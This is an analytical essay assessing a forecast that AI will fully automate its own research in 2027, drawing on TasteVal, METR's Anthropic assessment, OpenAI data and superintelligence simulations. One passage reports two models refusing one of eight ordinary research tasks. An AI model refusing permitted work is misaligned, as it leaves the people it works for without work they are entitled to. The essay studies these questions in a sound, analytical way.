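The acceleration that Clark cited appears only in the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8). Even the fast end of that interval, 8.4 months, is slower than the slow end for the compute multiplier since December 2025, 5.0 months.

Two of the best models, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.0, differ much more in compute multiplier (2.30 against 1.29) than in final score (1.14 against 1.11). The tasks still leave room for higher scores, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose best possible score is far beyond what experts reach. A likely reason for the small gap in scores is that the last improvements take the longest, so a model that becomes twice as efficient finishes only slightly ahead.

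The compute multiplier matters more for a laboratory that is short of chips, because a researcher who needs half the chip time can finish twice as many projects on the same hardware. The performance multiplier matters more if the laboratory needs results that its best people can't reach at all, and by that measure the models are only slightly ahead.

The gap widens quickly if both trends continue. About 15 months separate Opus 5.5's release in late September 2026 from the end of 2027, and the best model would then score as follows:

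| Trend | September 2026 | End of 2027 | What the later figure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, doubling every 5.0 months | 2.3 | About 18 | The expert's 40-hour result in 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Compute multiplier, doubling every 3.0 months | 2.3 | About 74 | The same result in 33 minutes |
| Compute multiplier, doubling every 1.7 months | 2.3 | About 1,040 | The same result in just over 2 minutes |
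| Performance multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months | 1.14 | About 2.3 | A little over twice the expert's improvement |

The 1.7-month row shows why these figures should not be taken literally. Two minutes is hardly enough to train even a small model once, so even the best researcher could not work that fast. TasteVal's scale could still reach 1,000, because it compares new models with recent ones and converts the result, but the number would no longer describe a speed comparison with a person that anyone could actually run.

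A multiplier of 18 or 74 doesn't imply a date for full RSI, because nobody knows what multiplier full RSI requires, or whether any multiplier would be enough. Suppose people still choose the problems, which takes a tenth of the project's original time, and AI does everything else. By Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 18 on everything else would make the whole project 6.7 times faster, and a multiplier of 74 would make it 8.9 times faster. Handing over the last tenth would therefore speed up the project more than quadrupling the AI's efficiency. Neither case would be full RSI, because people would still be doing part of the work.

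### New combinations of known parts

TasteVal would support Clark's forecast more strongly if the models had won with new ideas of their own, since a lack of creativity was his main reason in May for doubting 2027. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by sorting 540 of the models' official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. They sorted the experts' submissions in the same way:

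| Class | What it means | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published components, each used essentially as published | 72% |
| Modified | At least one borrowed component has a changed structure | 8% |
| Invented | At least one structural component doesn't exist in the literature | None |

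None of the 540 model submissions counted as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then looked at about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of the runs, including failed and rejected ones, in case the models had tried something new and dropped it. They found no inventions there either. Another AI, Claude Fable 5.0, did the labelling. It could search the web and had up to 100 turns to look for earlier versions of each idea.

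The experts didn't invent anything either, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. The tasks are probably the reason, since a researcher with one chip, 40 hours and a clear score to improve does well by combining methods that already work. The human sample is also small. If experts invented something in one run out of 20, 24 runs would still contain no inventions 29% of the time.

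The better models rely less on ready-made recipes. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in every group above that. Modified submissions were rare (at most one in 30 for each model) until GPT-5.6 Sol.

This supports the part of Clark's argument that compares AI research to Lego. If most progress comes from putting known pieces together well, the best models can already do a lot of it. But his October argument also depends on AI having new ideas, and the evidence for that is incomplete. The results in mathematics show AI finding new ideas in a field where a computer can check them, while TasteVal shows AI running efficient experiments with ideas that people have already published. Neither shows an AI having a new idea about AI and proving by experiment that it works.

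Jaffe and Sherburn similarly think the progress so far in their own trend has come from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They expect that progress may slow if further gains depend on novel ideas.

### When the score is hidden

Frontier researchers rarely have a measure of progress as reliable as TasteVal's validation score, and they often have to invent their own. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, and they removed the validation data.

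On those four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, so both models lost at least half their efficiency. The size of the loss is very uncertain because there were only four tasks. The estimate that Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier has an interval of 19% to 104%, so it may have lost about four-fifths or nothing.

The experts didn't attempt the harder versions, and would probably have done worse on them too. The 0.54 figure compares a model that couldn't see its score with a person who could, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a lower bound on how the model would compare with people under equal conditions. They also note that the two models lost similar proportions, which gives no reason to think progress is slower when the goal is unclear.

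If hiding the scores sets models back by only a factor of two, the recent trend would make up the difference in three months. The models' behavior gives this optimistic reading some support. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 both built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly, while Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. But the harder tasks still had a single fixed score, which a laboratory does not have when deciding whether a model has become a better scientist.

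Fable 5.1's failure to repeat experiments would also do more harm in a laboratory. It does little harm on TasteVal because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise.

The most expensive experiments require another skill, predicting a result without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with 1,173 experiments from earlier TasteVal runs. They gave a model a description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that run and their scores, and asked it to predict the new score. They measured the error relative to the usual change from one score to the next. Simply repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.61. Random variation between training runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible.

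Models have closed about half of that gap. Their error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year, which is slow compared with the rapid growth of the compute multiplier. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap in October 2030 (interval October 2029 to December 2031). A model can do well on TasteVal without good predictions, because it can run an experiment that takes little compute and see the result. It could not do that with a training run that takes weeks and uses most of a company's chips.

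### From one chip to a laboratory

TasteVal's experiments run one at a time on a single chip, and scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes. Frontier laboratories run far larger experiments, and many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that this matters because more time lets a researcher learn from one result before designing the next experiment, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. A researcher who is good at learning step by step might therefore be less good at planning 1,000 experiments before seeing any results.

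Jaffe and Sherburn think the difference probably works in the models' favor, and that efficiency with many chips is growing even faster than efficiency with one. But TasteVal has no data on this, and it doesn't test whether agents can coordinate while they work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks 7.5 on METR's 16-point scale of task messiness, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's original time-horizon test. TasteVal is therefore more realistic than many benchmarks, though they admit that the kinds of mess it lacks are among the most important in frontier research.

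Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, so their scores come from the other seven. This barely affects the comparison, since Opus 5.5 scores 2.25 when everyone is compared on the same seven. But an AI that refuses some tasks can't do all the work of a laboratory. A company could presumably remove such refusals from a model it used only for its own research.

There are also good reasons to think TasteVal understates what AI can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made only a limited effort to get the best performance from the models, and they kept Opus 4.8 as the Coder throughout, although newer models were available. The models' runs also cost much less than the experts', so equal budgets would pay for much more thinking or repeated attempts. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking during experiments reached a performance multiplier of 1.29 on six of the tasks, higher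 than Opus 5.5's 1.14, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

The laboratories may not have been training their models for this skill at all. If so, the recent trend is a by-product of general progress and could speed up once they start. This reason matters most for a forecast about 2027 because it affects the rate of growth. A fixed error in the level matters much less. If performance doubles every three months, even misjudging today's models by a factor of two shifts the trend by only three months in either direction.

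### Choosing what to work on

Because TasteVal supplies the problem, it measures only *experimental* research taste, not the ability to choose questions that matter. Clark left out "experimental" when he wrote about the growth of research taste, which makes the result sound broader than it is.

Two other benchmarks test more of this missing part, and models do much worse on both. In TASTE, models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 77% for researchers, and that Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing. Yet Opus 5.0 has a higher compute multiplier than the best experts on TasteVal, so being good at running experiments doesn't seem to give a model an expert's sense of which project to start.

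The comparison with people is less clear than those figures suggest. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings, while the models judged without discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence and that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 77% therefore reflects people's judgments after discussion, on the cases where they were most confident. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points.

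Fable 5's mistakes may also have a fairly simple cause. On 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, it agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. A specific bias like this may be easier to correct through training than a general lack of judgment.

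*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents come up with their own research ideas. It gave them the scientific literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including automated research, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. In the works they cited, the proposals were on average about 26% as similar to the human papers as those papers were to one another. In their ideas, they were about 18% as similar.

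The agents often arrived at the same problems as people, for the same reasons, but rarely at the same methods. In one case, a human paper and an AI proposal both addressed the time a large model loses loading parts of itself into memory. The human authors retrained the model to favor parts it had used recently. The AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding software to predict which parts the model would need next.

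A model can fail to predict what people will publish and still have good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, so the reviews are better evidence of quality than the matching scores. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half model proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71, although the proposals were nearly as well presented. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored even lower, at 47, so they don't look like good ideas that people had overlooked.

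Selection probably accounts for some of the difference, since people tend to write papers about projects that worked, and the proposals had not been filtered that way. The models were also weaker than the leaders on TasteVal, and the only one from Anthropic was the small Claude Haiku 4.5. IdeaTaste is therefore poor evidence about what Opus 5.5 could propose. IdeaTaste also came out in November, so Clark could not have taken it into account.

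Zhong and colleagues concluded that the agents were weakest at turning a known problem into a concrete plan, yet the best models do something close to this better than experts on TasteVal. Stronger models may fully explain the difference. But feedback probably matters too, because an agent in IdeaTaste had to commit to a plan without running anything, while Opus 5.5 could revise its plan after each experiment. The slow progress at predicting results fits this explanation. If it is right, AI will first take over research where feedback is quick and cheap, and only later the few very large decisions that a laboratory can't test in advance.

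### What the result does to forecasting models

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) to work out what it would imply for self-improvement. The model simulates three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the top human researcher's and the company no longer needs human researchers. This is the model's nearest equivalent to Clark's full RSI. In the third, AI keeps improving itself, possibly as far as superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI that is further ahead of the best people, at virtually all mental work, than they are ahead of the median professional.

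The third stage goes fastest when there is a "taste-only singularity". This means that each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before purely because research taste improves, with no help from extra chips or better coding. Whether it happens depends on a race between better taste and harder problems. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and the number of experiments stays fixed, the model's equations reduce to

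growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − β)

Here *m* is how fast taste improves as *S* rises, and β is how fast further progress gets harder. If *m* is larger than β, growth speeds up. For example, if one doubling of efficiency makes research taste three times as good and the next doubling twice as hard, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long. If taste instead becomes twice as good and the next doubling three times as hard, that doubling takes one and a half times as long, and the explosion dies out.

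TasteVal bears on *m*. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had assumed about 8 points per doubling. Replacing his figure with theirs in 10,000 simulations had these effects:

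| | Kokotajlo's figure | TasteVal's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and state the assumptions they depend on. The recent trend has to continue, and it has to hold for frontier research as well as for small tasks on one chip. The parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, have to improve as fast as the parts it does. The results of TASTE and IdeaTaste make this last assumption the hardest to accept. The rest of the simulation uses Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, and the AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's values are based on data, while the others are intuitive guesses.

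The measurement is also less decisive than the change from 51% to 88% suggests. The interval around the 4.6-point estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8, so TasteVal's data are compatible with almost no change to his forecast.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had seen early results from TasteVal by August. They had helped design the benchmark, and research taste was central to their model. Even so, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter since the previous update. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, but Kokotajlo left his alone because it was already higher. They shifted to 2027 in November, in a forecast that led with METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

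The simulation also estimates something different from Clark's forecast. A taste-only singularity is about how fast AI improves once it has taken over the coding, so the 88% isn't the probability of full RSI, in 2027 or at any other time. The median of late November 2028 (2028.9) is for superintelligence, which comes later than full RSI in the model. A company could reach full RSI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, but the simulation gives no new date for when human researchers become unnecessary.

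Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their figure in a second model, an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up progress in algorithms without outside help. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress on TasteVal's trend becomes self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The result therefore depends on complete automation, and Clark's forecast is about when that will happen.

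## How later evidence and other forecasters bear on 2027

The best evidence since Clark changed his date comes from inside his own company, Anthropic. METR, whose time horizons Clark had cited in May, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, 24 days after his newsletter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

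METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It based this mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

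The figure depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models make that reading untenable.

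METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This share matters more for self-improvement than the pace does, but it is also the hardest to check. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR's staff saw it, so their estimate is better informed than any outsider's could be, but they wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

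METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of model training. This matters more for full RSI than the doubling does. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. Press coverage focused on the pace and made it sound broader than METR had. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

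### What a doubled pace would do to the date

A rough calculation shows how much a change of pace could matter. Clark's May numbers put an even chance at around the end of August 2028, about 28 months after he published them. Suppose he had assumed the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and progress instead ran faster from May 2026 onward. The even-chance date would then move as follows:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Where the figure comes from | Even-chance date |
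|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's overall range | February 2028 |
| 1.4 times | Index with all developers' models | January 2028 |
| 1.9 times | Index with Anthropic's models | July 2027 |
| 3 times | High end of METR's overall range | February 2027 |

METR's main estimate would comfortably justify 2027, while the figure for all developers would fall just short of justifying it. The table probably overstates the change, though. The acceleration began in late 2025, so the benchmarks Clark used in May already reflected several months of it, and he may have expected it to continue. The calculation also holds only if the remaining work is like the work already done. The abilities AI still lacks, such as choosing problems and running a large training project alone, are the ones an index of well-specified tasks measures least.

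### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to a comparison of successive versions of its share-sale filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic said it based the new conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

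A company can meet this threshold in two very different ways. Anthropic relied on the one about pace, which requires a year of progress to equal two years at the baseline rate. AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the policy lets the company "observe or expect" the doubling. The other way is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is similar to Clark's full RSI, and the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to it.

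This doesn't rule out 2027. If the doubled pace lasts, the period from that filing to the end of 2027 will bring more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But Anthropic having met its threshold for automated research doesn't mean that AI can nearly do the research alone, which is covered by the other half of the policy.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of progress below the threshold of a factor of 2, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. Anthropic also admitted in its filing that it had previously identified such an acceleration only after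 it happened.

A determination based on expectations is weaker evidence than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Still, investors can sue a company that misleads them in a share-sale document, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful in its filing than Clark has in a newsletter. At the least, the filing shows that his expectation of faster progress was the company's official position within a month of his forecast.

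### Everyday research at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come from a different company and describe tasks that researchers actually gave to AI agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached about $23,000. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

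The unevenness matters because full RSI requires agents to do the whole job. If an agent watches a training run well but usually fails to write the code for running the finished model, its company still needs engineers. The weakness is also surprising, because writing that code is engineering, the part of AI research that Clark's May argument treated as nearly solved.

OpenAI's overall figure is also lower than benchmark results would suggest. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks of at least 16 hours in the spring. Half a year later, OpenAI's agents succeeded a little under half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. The models and tasks differ, and researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the result in either direction. But a gap of at least fourfold is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a company can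 delegate.

Even so, the odds of success rose quickly, from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If they kept multiplying at that rate, agents would complete about 87% of such tasks by the end of 2027. An agent with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only about a quarter of the time, so it would have to catch and fix its own mistakes to run a project lasting months. Two measurements are too few for a serious forecast, but they fit better with AI doing most of the work in 2027 than with AI needing no human intervention.

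OpenAI's target is also later than Clark's date. In September the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher is probably an easier milestone than full RSI, since a company could run thousands of them and still need people to decide what to work on. If OpenAI doesn't have one until March 2028, it will not reach full RSI in 2027. However, a target isn't a forecast, and OpenAI could finish early. Clark's forecast would also come true if any other company reached full RSI in 2027.

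AI compares less favorably with people on FrontierML than on TasteVal. With a budget of $200, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.8 points on FrontierML and the human researcher scored 66.1. Whether AI is already better than people at running research therefore depends partly on the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR do not expect this problem to ease soon. They reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

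### From faster progress to full automation

Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster whom Clark had cited in May, drew a dramatic conclusion from her colleagues' assessment. She had not worked on it or seen the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive:

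1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If AI sped up only the algorithms, those must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to √(labor × chips). With no extra chips, labor has to rise by the square of two or three, which is four to nine times.
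3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the present boost at perhaps ten times.

Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff are similar, at about 12 times. The median estimate in the company's March poll was about four. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. She writes that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

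Her second step depends on how many chips the researchers had, and Karthik Tadepalli disputes it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing their ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but chips for experiments are a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

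software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × chips^0.45

If the chips for experiments stayed the same, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labor. If labor and chips rose together, it would take only 2.5 times as much of each, and the extra chips would account for much of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

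This weakens the case for 2027 but does not refute it. A company can quickly run more copies of a model if it has the chips, but those copies compete with experiments for the same hardware, and new data centers take time to build. If each gain in research labor needs a matching gain in chips, the feedback will be slower than Cotra's extrapolation implies. In the event Clark forecasts, the AI has enough computing power, but a shortage could still delay the research needed to develop that AI.

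Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automated AI research at Forethought, finds strong support in METR's results for full automation coming sooner (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He had underestimated both how good AI already was at research and how fast it was improving. He moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He argues that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a lack of chips holds back all progress, but that shortages could still take effect later. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in larger training runs, so progress on them would depend on having more chips.

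Clark's forecast needs only the conclusion about full automation. On that point, Davidson's reading supports him, although Davidson gives no year.

### Who agrees with whom, and on what evidence

Several forecasts now point to 2027, but they don't all concern the same event:

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI can develop its own successor with no human involved | 2027 more likely than 2028 | Forecast without a probability |
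| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Company target |
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 | Extrapolation |
| Benjamin Todd | Research is near full automation | "Plausibly" by the end of 2027 | Extrapolation |
| Mowshowitz | Full RSI | Possibly before November 2027 | Naive extrapolation |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | Naive extrapolation |

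In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, extended a trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI was doing. He projected near full automation by the end of 2027. That would leave some human work, so his date is compatible with full recursive self-improvement in 2028. Cotra describes a much more demanding event than Clark does, but she presents it as where a compounding trend would lead, not as what she expects.

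The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast to 2027 in November. Its nearest equivalent to Clark's event is an AI that matches the top human researcher's taste, whereas Clark's event requires an AI to complete a whole project without people. The two would probably happen close together, but an AI could match the best researcher's judgment and still need someone to fix a failing training run.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. Cotra, Davidson, Tadepalli and Mowshowitz all reason from METR's assessment, and the AI Futures Project gave it first place in its November forecast. METR and Todd both relied on data from Anthropic. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for comments. Forecasters from that project had also supported the design of TasteVal, which Clark cited. If Anthropic's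 index exaggerates the company's progress, most of these people's forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

METR's staff were working at Anthropic when Clark wrote the October newsletter, and he may well have seen some of the same internal results. An outsider who learned of the doubled pace in November has good reason to expect full RSI sooner. But someone who had already moved their estimate because Clark is an insider should be careful about moving it again because of METR's finding, since both may be based on the same data.

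Greenblatt's case is more informative because he had doubted that progress would be this fast. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result well above a doubter's range is stronger evidence than agreement among people who already expected it. OpenAI's figures are also useful because they don't depend on Anthropic's data, but they support rapid progress more clearly than they support any particular year.

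Clark doesn't appear to have restated or revised his October forecast of 2027 in issue 477 of *Import AI* or since. He has not said whether METR's assessment or Anthropic's filing made him more confident.

### Doubts that a faster pace doesn't answer

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The answer affects what would count as fulfilling Clark's forecast. When Model A builds Model B, Model A does not change. The system that improves is larger than either model and today includes chips, data, a company's code and the people who decide what "better" means.

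Under Clark's definition of self-improvement, the AI is given computing power but must do all the research itself. By a broader definition, in which the "self" is the whole company, self-improvement has already arrived, as Clark said in June. It may never happen if the "self" is a single model with nothing supplied from outside, since every model needs hardware and electricity.

People still set the goal in both TasteVal and Anthropic's April experiment. Suppose that in late 2027 a company gives a model a thousand tests and asks for a successor that does better on them. If the model succeeds, the company could reasonably say that AI built its own successor. A critic could reply, about the same training run, that writing the tests was research and that people did it.

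This is a good reason to state precisely what humans contribute, but it only weakly supports expecting a later date, because an AI that could do everything except write the tests would already change the industry, whatever people called it.

The doubts about measurement bear more directly on the year. Bot Mutiny reports that METR lists reasons the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate, including causes other than AI and an unusually slow period before the speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR considers the link between scores on well-specified tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which Mowshowitz sees as support for short timelines. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR's staff looked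 for the ones that would matter most in 2027.

Rao objected in May that AI can do many parts of the job without being able to do all of it. His objection therefore still holds after the autumn's evidence, though more narrowly. The engineering is advancing faster than he or Greenblatt had reason to expect, but neither METR nor OpenAI reported an AI directing a frontier training project from the choice of ideas to the finished model, and there is still no public demonstration of one doing so.
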